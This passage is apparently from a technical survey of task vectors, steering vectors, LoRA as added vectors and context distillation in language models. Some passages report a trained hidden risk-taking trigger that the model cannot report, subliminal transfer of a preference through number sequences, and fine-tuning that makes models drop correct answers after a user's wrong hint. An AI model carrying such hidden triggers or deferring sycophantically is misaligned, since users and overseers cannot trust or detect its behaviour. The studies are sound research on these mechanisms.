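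A task vector can be more useful than one ordinary demonstration. LLaMA 13B scored 73.5% on translation with a vector and no demonstrations, and 57.8% with one real demonstration. On factual questions, the two scores were about equal. The vector blends ten examples, which can evidently specify a task better than a single example. Dong and colleagues also inserted a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations. On two-way tasks, accuracy was 72.5% with these vectors, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 67.2% with none.

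A model can also learn from its prompt without forming a strong task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks such as linear regression. In a three-layer model, inserting a task vector gave an average squared error of about 0.25, which was better than the 1.2 for random predictions but somewhat worse than with the examples in the prompt. In deeper models, the task information seemed to be spread over several layers, and no single vector captured it well. When the training prompts had a separator between input and output, as in the method of Hendel and colleagues, the researchers found no sign of a task vector.

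Part of what a fixed vector misses is that demonstrations affect different queries differently, which also prevents a single weight patch from being exact. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, judged vectors by the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with the demonstrations and with the vector. A lower divergence generally went with higher accuracy. They then replaced the fixed vector with a linear function of the query's own hidden state h:

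v = Wh

W was fitted to make Wh as close as possible to the change that demonstrations cause in the final hidden state. Across eight classification tasks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods. The improvement supports the idea that the effect of demonstrations varies with the query, though fitting W requires additional unlabelled queries.

### Demonstrations that rearrange hidden states

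Demonstrations can also change how a model represents the rest of its prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues studied this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), using a puzzle about a hidden map. In the simplest version, 16 fruits lie on a four-by-four grid that the prompt never shows. The prompt lists the fruits in the order a random walk visits them, so consecutive fruits are always neighbours. It then gives a few pairs in which the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first, and the model has to find the fruit two steps to the right of a new one.

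Language models are bad at this puzzle when they see no solved examples first. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved puzzles before the new one, and accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models they tested and on all five grid shapes. The fruits were in different places in each puzzle, so the solved ones could not reveal where any fruit was in the new one.

To see whether the model had worked out the map, they trained a linear probe P. It predicts whether two fruits u and v are neighbours from the distance

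‖Pᵀ(h_u − h_v)‖²

where h_u and h_v are the average hidden states of the two fruits in the random walk. The probe worked about equally well with any number of solved puzzles, so the model had already worked out the map without them. But a probe trained on prompts with many solved puzzles failed on prompts with none. The map was in both sets of hidden states, but in different directions.

Adding one fixed vector to the hidden state of every fruit could not have caused this, because the vector would cancel in h_u − h_v. The solved puzzles must have changed the fruits' positions relative to each other in the full hidden space, while leaving the map readable. A fixed vector added at an earlier layer might still cause such a change, because later layers are nonlinear.

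Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the hidden states and, as a control, erased an equal number of random directions. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained solved puzzles. The solved puzzles therefore seem to have helped partly by making the model use a map it already had. They may also have taught it shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the fruits.

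### Instructions and demonstrations for the same task

The function vectors discussed so far came from demonstrations, but an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" can also specify a task. Davidson and colleagues adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with unrelated text of similar length and probability, or with an instruction for another task. They then looked for the heads that restored the right answer.

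In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations have 4 heads in common. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from such a model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The demonstration heads also had larger individual effects, so the model seems to spread the computation over more heads when it follows an instruction.

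Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads chosen for one kind of prompt with the average outputs recorded for the other. Vectors built from instruction heads and demonstration outputs usually worked better than vectors built from demonstration heads and instruction outputs. Instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while demonstration heads seem to contribute less to following instructions. Adding the instruction and demonstration vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came simply from making a larger change to the model's activations.

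Instruction vectors worked best in post-trained models, which are base models trained further to act as assistants. In the OLMo 2 family, both supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, improved these vectors. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Davidson and colleagues also added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level of the post-trained model with the same vector. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

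The three successes suggest that fine-tuning taught these models to turn an instruction into a representation that the base model could already use. Luo and colleagues also found transfer in the opposite direction when they inserted task vectors from two language models into versions fine-tuned to handle images. These vectors worked at least as well on image queries as the fine-tuned models' own, so fine-tuning on images had largely preserved the earlier task representations.

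Other evidence suggests that models process instructions and demonstrations more similarly than their function vectors indicate. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) passed the outputs of individual attention heads through the unembedding and looked for words describing the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B produced "cities" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and a list of example capitals. The same head produced "companies" for questions about who makes a product. They call heads like this lexical task heads, and on average 73% of those they found for a task were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

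To check that the heads have the same function with instructions as with demonstrations, they recorded the heads' average outputs under one kind of prompt and inserted them, at increasing strengths, into a bare query. Outputs from instructions and demonstrations raised accuracy similarly, while outputs from a related task did not. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Prompts that led to right answers activated these heads more strongly than prompts that failed, and increasing the activation corrected some failures.

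The 73% and the 4 out of 20 measure different things, because Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected them by the words in their outputs. The second criterion is quite loose, since a head needs only one matching word among its top ten in at least 10% of the prompts of that kind. Using the same list of words for both kinds of prompt also makes overlap more likely. Still, the insertion experiment shows that instructions and demonstrations use some of the same components, even if the heads with the largest effects are mostly different.

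Luo and colleagues copied whole hidden states, as Hendel and colleagues had done, and reported that instructions, text examples and image examples all gave similar task vectors. For image queries, a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples. This is compatible with the results of Davidson and colleagues, because the outputs of different attention heads can add up to similar hidden states.

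To show that fine-tuning works in its own way, a fine-tuned model would have to differ from prompted models by more than prompted models differ from one another. If a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model shared only 4 of its 20 most important heads with the same model given demonstrations, that would not be enough, because an instruction and a set of demonstrations share no more than that, and neither changes any weights. For the same reason, the low similarity that Mishra and colleagues found in the middle layers is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms.

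## Fine-tuning that acts as an added vector

A single vector can often replace the demonstrations in a prompt. Similarly, when LoRA teaches a model a narrow task or habit, adding a fixed vector to the hidden states can often reproduce most of the effect without the weight change.

A weight change ΔW adds ΔWx to a matrix's output, which differs for every input x. But if μ is the average input, then

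ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, so it acts as a steering vector. The second term varies with the input. Fine-tuning amounts to adding a vector if the first term alone produces the new behaviour.

A large shared component can inflate the similarity between the additions, as it can with hidden states, so high similarity is not enough to show that fine-tuning acts as a constant added vector. For example, if the inputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1) and ΔW multiplies each entry by 0.3, the additions are (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the small second entry could still be the part that matters. Researchers therefore have to test the constant part by itself.

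### Facts that the training data never state

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw conclusions from facts scattered across their training examples. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked which city it was. In another, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, that was identified only by a meaningless codename, and was then asked to describe the function. In a third, it was trained to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, and was then asked which kind it chooses.

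They applied LoRA at rank 64 to the MLPs. Training a single layer worked at least as well as training all of them. On the city and function tasks, LoRA on all layers hardly generalized, probably because it overfitted. The best layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for the city of Tokyo.

At those layers, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector LoRA added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. So LoRA added vectors along nearly the same line, though their lengths could vary.

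They extracted this direction either by taking the first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the recorded vectors, or by scaling each vector to length one and averaging them. They set the length of the extracted vector to LoRA's average push in that direction, removed LoRA, and added the vector to the original model. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in the early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well overall.

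Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. For cities and functions, however, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename's tokens, which makes it more like a definition of a new word than a change in the model's general behaviour.

The obvious guess at this definition is the hidden state for "London" minus the hidden state for the codename. Steering with that difference also worked in early layers, but the difference had very low similarity to the trained vectors. Trained vectors from different random starting points also had little similarity to one another. Two vectors can therefore have almost the same effect on behaviour without pointing in similar directions.

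A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, made the model almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change the last token's queries so that the token attends to any trigger in the prompt. When the researchers restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. Neither this vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had such a trigger.

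### Models that describe their own training

The risk task tests whether a model can describe a habit it acquired in training, which is a limited form of self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this task and added two others. In one, the model learned to write insecure code, and in the other, to play a game in which it has to get someone to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

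| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

This supports the findings of Wang and colleagues in other models and on harder tasks, but the setup partly guarantees the result, because rank-1 LoRA can only add multiples of one vector. The experiment does show that the multiple can be constant. Rank-32 LoRA on all layers did somewhat better on the word game (72% and 68%), so the rank-1 version probably missed something there.

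The vectors were also specific to the habit, with no sign of a general vector for self-description. In a model trained separately on risky choices and insecure code, the two sets of vectors had little similarity, and using one set for the other task gave rates of only 10% to 22%.

### A wider test

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested the constant part of LoRA separately in 18 models. At every matrix, they replaced what LoRA added with its average over inputs. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, this kept 85% of LoRA's improvement over the original model. Subtracting the average instead, which leaves only the varying part, kept 61%. The constant part is therefore usually enough to produce most of the improvement, but the varying part alone can often produce much of it too.

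Their study also tested LoRA matrices of random numbers, a control that Wang and colleagues lacked. The changes in hidden states had an average cosine similarity to their own mean of 0.84 with the random matrices, compared with 0.91 after training. Most of the alignment therefore does not come from learning, as in the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1).

The constant part did worst on a lookup table of arbitrary word pairs, where it kept 64% of the improvement. This makes sense, because the model could not have learned the pairs beforehand and each input needs a different answer.

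Gröger and colleagues then trained only one vector per layer. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. The two methods also tended to correct the same mistakes. Of the questions that one method newly answered correctly, the other also answered 82% correctly, compared with 51% expected by chance.

### Training only vectors for mathematics

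Most of those tasks need only a short answer, but a mathematics problem can take many steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They compared training one vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA, and all the weights. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

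| Test and model | Before | Vectors only | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
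| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors did at least as well as training all the weights in two of the eight cases and recovered 80% to 94% of the gain in the other six. LoRA closed 43% to 84% of the remaining gap in five of those six cases and none of it in the sixth. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning skills that the original model already has.

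Only answers in a required format counted, so for models that started near zero, much of the gain probably came from learning that format. The models that started at around 30% or higher are a better test of reasoning, and the vectors recovered at least 88% of the gain in those too.

The gap suggests that some of the changes made by training depend on the input. LoRA can make a different addition for a geometry problem than for one about fractions. A vector makes the same addition for both, so any difference in how the model processes them has to come from the original layers. LoRA has not necessarily created a new skill, since it could be selecting more precisely among existing ones. The gap may also be partly due to optimization, because Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings.

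Steering and fine-tuning also change different quantities. If a block receives x and adds F(x), fine-tuning the block changes only F(x), whereas steering after the block changes the sum x + F(x). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can each express functions the other cannot, and reports that training both together gives better results than either alone.

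### What a vector does at different depths

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time in a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six mathematics tests before training, 43.8% after training all its weights and 42.9% with a vector at every layer. A single vector raised the average to about 40% at a middle layer and to 29.4% at the last layer.

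A vector added at the last layer can only change the model's scores for the next token, because no later layers process it. The trained vector mainly made answers begin with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of the original model's prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from training the vector.

The vector at the second-to-last layer worked mainly through the MLP of the final block and barely changed the attention weights. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

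Vectors added in earlier layers change direction as they pass through the network. One layer later, the change in the hidden state had a similarity of at least 0.8 to its average over inputs. A few layers after that, this change was nearly perpendicular to the vector that training had found for that layer. But by the final layer, the average effects of vectors from all layers except the last were similar, at 0.75 or higher. Comparing vectors at one layer can therefore miss a similarity that appears only later.

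### A direction that the base model already has

All these vectors are added to a model whose other weights have not changed. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to a direction it already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found an example in backtracking, where a reasoning model stops, often writes "Wait", and tries another approach.

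They ran a reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same text, written by the reasoning model. In each model, they averaged the layer-10 hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted the average over the whole text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more but did not make the base model backtrack. The later layers of the two models must therefore respond differently to the same direction, so this training did more than add a vector.

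The difference in the vectors' effects is more surprising than their similarity. Both models were processing text that was about to backtrack, and the base model may represent this whether or not it can use the information to backtrack itself. Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models. The direction was also often active when no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

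### Forgetting as a failure to activate a task

If fine-tuning often works by pushing a model towards one task, it could also push the model away from other tasks without erasing its ability to do them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* by fine-tuning four chat models on one task after another. After each task, they recalculated the function vectors for abilities the models had from the start.

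Performance generally fell when an ability's function vector moved away from its original direction, and recovered when the vector moved back. In one sequence of tasks, the vector's similarity to its original direction accounted for 87% of the variation in scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages. The recovery suggests that forgetting was not permanent. One model's object-counting score fell to 67% of its original level and then, two tasks later, rose to 122%.

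Jiang and colleagues also added the original function vector to a fine-tuned model, which raised HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average in one setting. Subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task raised another model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither change should have helped if training had overwritten the ability. The researchers conclude that new tasks overshadow old ones, so that an input no longer activates the right function.

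The conclusion is plausible for at least part of the loss. The gains are somewhat overstated because they are the best results from five possible layers, and they do not rule out some real erasure. Jiang and colleagues then added terms to the training loss that kept the function vectors stable. In Llama 2 7B, after training on a series of classification tasks, this raised the average score with demonstrations from 27.7 to 53.2, close to the original 54.4. The model still learned the new tasks.

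### Do prompts and fine-tuning add the same vector?

A prompt and a weight change can each be approximated by an added vector and still work through different mechanisms. For example, one vector could make a model answer in French by changing how it processes the question, and another by raising the scores of French words at the end. The mechanism is shared only if the vectors are the same or act through the same later layers. Wang, Bozoukov, Ward and their colleagues did not compare their vectors with ones from prompts. Jiang and colleagues showed that a vector from demonstrations still works after fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning had added the same vector. Three studies from 2026 made a more direct comparison.

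Gröger and colleagues taught models behaviours such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input, using either four demonstrations in the prompt or LoRA. The average change from the demonstrations was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that LoRA added. On its own, this average change kept 64% of the improvement for styles of answering and 46% for simple rules, compared with 87% and 89% for LoRA. The researchers conclude that in-context learning uses a different mechanism, which depends more on the input.

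The vectors they compared are not quite equivalent, because the LoRA vector is what LoRA adds at one layer, while the demonstration vector is the total change in the hidden state up to that layer. Comparing total changes for both is fairer, and gave similarities of about 0.4 to 0.5 in the late layers for these behaviours. The total changes were still unrelated in the early layers, so LoRA and the demonstrations do seem to change the hidden state differently at first.

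*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a much closer match. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved something, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then used LoRA to train a copy of the model on the numbers alone, and the copy also came to prefer cats. The average change caused by the system prompt in the first model was closely aligned with the change caused by training in the copy. The similarity was only about 0.1 when the numbers came from a model with a neutral prompt.

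Adding either vector to the original model could produce the preference. Undoing the change along the trained vector removed more than half of the copy's preference. Removing the prompt's vector while the first model wrote the numbers almost completely prevented the preference from spreading. Across 16 animals, the preferences that did not spread were generally those whose vectors steered the model poorly.

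This is good evidence that a prompt and fine-tuning can add nearly the same vector. But the training data came from the prompted model, so the copy was in effect learning to imitate the prompt. Ordinary training data might not produce the same match. Blank and colleagues also found that the preference spread with low-rank training but not with full fine-tuning.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared the later layers as well. They studied models that give up a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. In chat format, Llama-3.1-8B did this more often after fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations, or when eight ordinary exchanges came before the question. None of this material was designed to teach the model to follow hints.

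The vectors from supervised fine-tuning and from the eight exchanges had a cosine similarity of 0.64 at one layer and 0.72 at another. Adding the fine-tuning vector to the base model raised the share of hinted wrong answers from 18% to 87–88%, and adding the vector from the eight exchanges raised it to 53–62%. A random vector had no effect. Another vector from the same fine-tuned model, recorded on prompts that were not multiple-choice questions, had a similarity of about 0.7 to the first fine-tuning vector but raised the share only to 28%, so a similarity of 0.7 is not enough to predict that two vectors will have the same effect.

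Experiments on attention heads provide stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint, which reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers in models fine-tuned on about 200 conversations. When the eight exchanges were in the prompt, resetting six heads from the same circuit reversed 53% of the changes. Resetting random sets of heads reversed at most 7%. For this behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning both seem to activate a circuit that the base model already had, even though their vectors are only partly alike.

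## Training a model to behave as if prompted

The copy that came to prefer cats had in effect learned to imitate a prompted model. Researchers do this deliberately with context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to give the outputs that the same model gives with one. Fine-tuning should be most likely to reproduce a prompt's internal effects here, because the training targets come from the prompted model.

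### The objective

Two copies of a model start with the same weights θ₀. One copy, the teacher, keeps these weights and reads a prompt c followed by an input x. The other, the student, reads only x, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = KL( p_θ₀(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

averaged over many inputs. The answer y usually has several tokens, so the loss adds up the divergence at each token, with both copies reading the same answer so far. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, contrast this with ordinary distillation, where the teacher and student have different weights from the start. Here only the prompt separates them.

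Suppose the prompt tells the model to moderate comments strictly, and the next token must be "harmful" or "harmless". For one comment, the teacher gives "harmful" 80% and the student gives it 10%. The loss is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36

The distillation loss falls to 0.09 when the student gives "harmful" a probability of 60%, and to zero at 80%, where it matches the prompted model. At 95%, the loss would rise again to 0.14. Distillation therefore also passes on the prompted model's uncertainty, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the label "harmful" would keep pushing the probability towards 100%.

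### Early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the method under the name "context distillation" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and wanted its effect without using that much of the context window. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect, because it makes the model treat similar text as more common, whereas the model treats a prompt as the text that has just come before. For example, a model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not start its next text with 64, though it picks up the counting pattern once someone continues the sequence.

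Their distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones, at least at the larger sizes. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues regard as weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt's text shrank considerably when they gave both models a short prompt after training.

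Snell and colleagues applied the method to many kinds of prompt. On ten language tasks, they measured how much a model's answers overlapped with reference answers. An 11-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 with instructions and examples and 9.0 without them. The distilled student scored 34.7 without them, recovering about three quarters of the difference, and needed 11 times fewer tokens per query.

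They also distilled demonstrations of turning questions into database queries. With eight demonstrations, the teacher scored 28.2% and the student 27.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight examples reached 18.9%. Part of the student's advantage probably comes from having more training data, since it trained on additional questions that the model had generated, with the teacher's answers as targets.

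Later work got similar results with newer models. *Prompt Baking* (2024) distilled demonstrations into Llama 3, and the resulting model came within 1.4% of the prompted accuracy on every benchmark tested.

### Learning from the student's own answers

In the early methods, the student trains on text that it did not write, often the teacher's answers. When it later writes an answer of its own, it may make a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice in continuing from there. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write the training answers:

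1. The student answers an input x without the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the input and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities at each token of that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those tokens.

The loss also uses the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which is 1.15 instead of 1.36 in the moderation example. The original divergence is large when the student rarely writes something the teacher often would, while the reverse is large when the student often writes something the teacher rarely would.

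The table compares this with the older method, which trains on the teacher's answers. For mathematics and the two games, Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and Sokoban (pushing a box to a target), the prompt was a set of notes the model had written about earlier problems. For the medical and safety questions, it was a system prompt.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompted | Distilled, teacher's answers | Distilled, own answers |
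|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

Both kinds of student did better than the prompted model they were imitating. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra training inputs, which the prompted model never saw. In mathematics and the games, they also reported whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test, which favours the trained models. A student with zero loss would match its teacher's probabilities, and therefore its accuracy, so a student that scores ten points higher is not a copy of its teacher, even in its outputs.

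The method needed only 50 training steps per prompt, but the student had to write 128 full answers at each step. It also depends on a fixed teacher. When Ye and colleagues updated the teacher along with the student, accuracy on Sokoban was 18.8% instead of 53.9%. Training on the student's own answers did less damage to its other abilities. In one experiment, they distilled a safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one, and the student scored about four points higher on medical questions than a student trained on the teacher's answers.

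*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) expresses both methods as the same loss, with the only difference being which model generates the answers. On a task built from Wikipedia, training on the teacher's answers improved the student faster at first but levelled off at lower performance.

### Writing the weights in one pass

All these methods need a new round of training for every prompt. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, replaced this with a hypernetwork, a second network whose output is a set of weights. It reads the main model's hidden states for a document c and writes LoRA matrices H(c), which the main model then uses to answer questions without the document. During its own training, the hypernetwork sees millions of documents and learns to minimize the usual loss,

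KL( p_θ₀(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ₀₊H(c)(y | x) )

averaged over documents and questions. The main model's weights θ₀ never change.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, Doc-to-LoRA recovered 82.5% of the score that the small model Gemma 2 2B gets when it reads the passage. Writing the weights took less than a second. Ordinary context distillation recovered less and took more than 100 seconds, mostly because another model first had to write practice questions. Even with 100 practice questions and over ten minutes per passage, it recovered only 65% on a smaller sample. More questions would probably have closed the gap, but would have taken even longer. On two of three sets of longer documents, however, Doc-to-LoRA recovered only about half of the score.

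In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a successor called CLIK, which generates the LoRA matrices for all layers together so that they can be adjusted to one another. Across six question-answering datasets, Qwen3-4B had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 50.4 when it read the document, 30.0 with CLIK's weights instead, and 16.8 with neither. With a version of Doc-to-LoRA that they retrained on the same data, it scored 13.6, lower than with neither.

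That last figure understates what Doc-to-LoRA stored. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 90% when the model read the passage. But its answers were long, although the question asked for the answer only, and F1 penalizes extra words. The weights stored the facts but made the model worse at following the instruction. None of the generators in this comparison had trained with instructions about format.

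CLIK took 427 milliseconds to convert a document of 2,048 tokens, compared with 182 for the model to read it once. After that, answering a new question took about as long with CLIK as with the document's stored keys and values, but CLIK used 40.5 MiB of memory per document instead of 288. Training the generator took 39,100 GPU-hours.

### Same outputs by different routes

The distillation loss compares only output probabilities. A student could achieve a low loss by recreating the hidden states that the prompt would have caused, or by storing suitable responses in parts of the network that the prompt didn't affect. It could also rely on an input feature that happens to predict the teacher's outputs.

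Snell and colleagues give an example of each kind of difference. In the first, the teacher added 8-digit numbers by writing out its working, and was right 93% of the time. The student trained only on the final answers and reached 95% without writing any working. The two cannot have used the same procedure, because the teacher could look back at carried digits it had written down, while the student had to work them out internally.

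In the second, a number at the start of the input told the student which of four tasks to do. When each task always came with its own type of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because it had learned to recognize the type of text and mostly ignored the number. A student trained with the texts mixed across tasks scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one. On its original training inputs, the student trained without mixing would have looked almost as good as the one trained with it.

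Four kinds of test could reveal more than the loss does.

A student that recreates the prompt's effect should have hidden states like the teacher's at the tokens they both read. *IA2* trained the student to match the teacher's attention outputs. But similar states may not be enough. *OPMD* (2026) mapped a teacher's hidden states into a different student model and found that a small reconstruction error did not guarantee that the student's later layers could use the result. This should be less of a problem in context distillation, because the student's later layers start out identical to the teacher's.

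One could find the attention heads that matter most in the prompted teacher and reset them in the student. The student's prompt contains no demonstrations, so the heads that attend to demonstrations in the teacher would matter in the student only if training had led them to produce the same output from the query alone. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a loss term that aligns corresponding heads in a teacher and a smaller student. Its students did better than those trained on outputs alone, which suggests that matching outputs does not reliably transfer the teacher's mechanism.

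This question is sharper for the hypernetworks Doc-to-LoRA and CLIK, because they change only MLP matrices, whereas a prompt acts through attention. Zhong and colleagues found that most of what varies between documents is in one of the two LoRA factors for the MLP's last matrix. Replacing this factor with one from another document reduced F1 on SQuAD from 46.3 to 8.1, while replacing the other factor reduced it only to 44.9. They caution that the first drop partly reflects a mismatch between factors generated for different documents. But a version of CLIK that generated only the first factor, and shared everything else between documents, still averaged 26.4.

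In that version, the document determines 16 vectors per layer, and the current token determines how much of each vector the MLP adds to the hidden state. This is close to steering with several vectors at once. The attention heads usually involved in processing the prompt could still play a role, since a vector added in one layer changes what attention does in the next.

A student that has stored responses to typical questions may behave differently from the prompted model on unusual ones. Charakorn and colleagues used Doc-to-LoRA, a hypernetwork, to convert the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into weights, then asked the model unrelated SQuAD questions without their passages. The model scored 0.201 with the sentence in its prompt and 0.096 with the generated weights. Ordinary context distillation scored 0.211, so the drop came from the hypernetwork, which had trained only on questions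 about the document it had just read.

CLIK did little harm to the model's answers to unrelated questions. When a document contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the document 85% of the time if it was in the prompt, but only 56% of the time with CLIK's weights. The model's original knowledge interferes more with a document stored in its weights than with one in the prompt.

If the student already behaves as if prompted, one might expect that giving it the actual prompt again would make no difference.

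### What happens when the prompt returns

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that giving a distilled student the prompt often makes it perform worse. They distilled prompts on the student's own answers in 14 configurations of model and task, then tested each student with and without the prompt. They measured harm as the share of the items a student got right without the prompt that it got wrong with the prompt.

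Restoring the prompt lowered accuracy in eight of the 14 configurations. The loss was between 9.5 and 18.2 points in four of them and about two points or less in the other four. The table shows a selection of the results. Each pair of figures gives accuracy, or the share of games won, first without the prompt and then with it. "Anchored" refers to the proposed remedy.

| Task and student | Original model | Distilled | Harm | Anchored | Harm |
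|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 / 73.2% | 74.8 / 65.3% | 15.7% | 74.7 / 75.3% | 1.6% |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 / 79.2% | 77.1 / 75.0% | 10.8% | 78.0 / 77.9% | 4.0% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 / 74.1% | 73.8 / 77.5% | 4.8% | 74.4 / 74.4% | 2.0% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 / 43.0% | 51.8 / 40.6% | 22.1% | 51.3 / 50.5% | 8.1% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B with 4B teacher | 27.3 / 27.3% | 51.0 / 32.8% | 35.7% | 52.6 / 53.6% | 2.4% |
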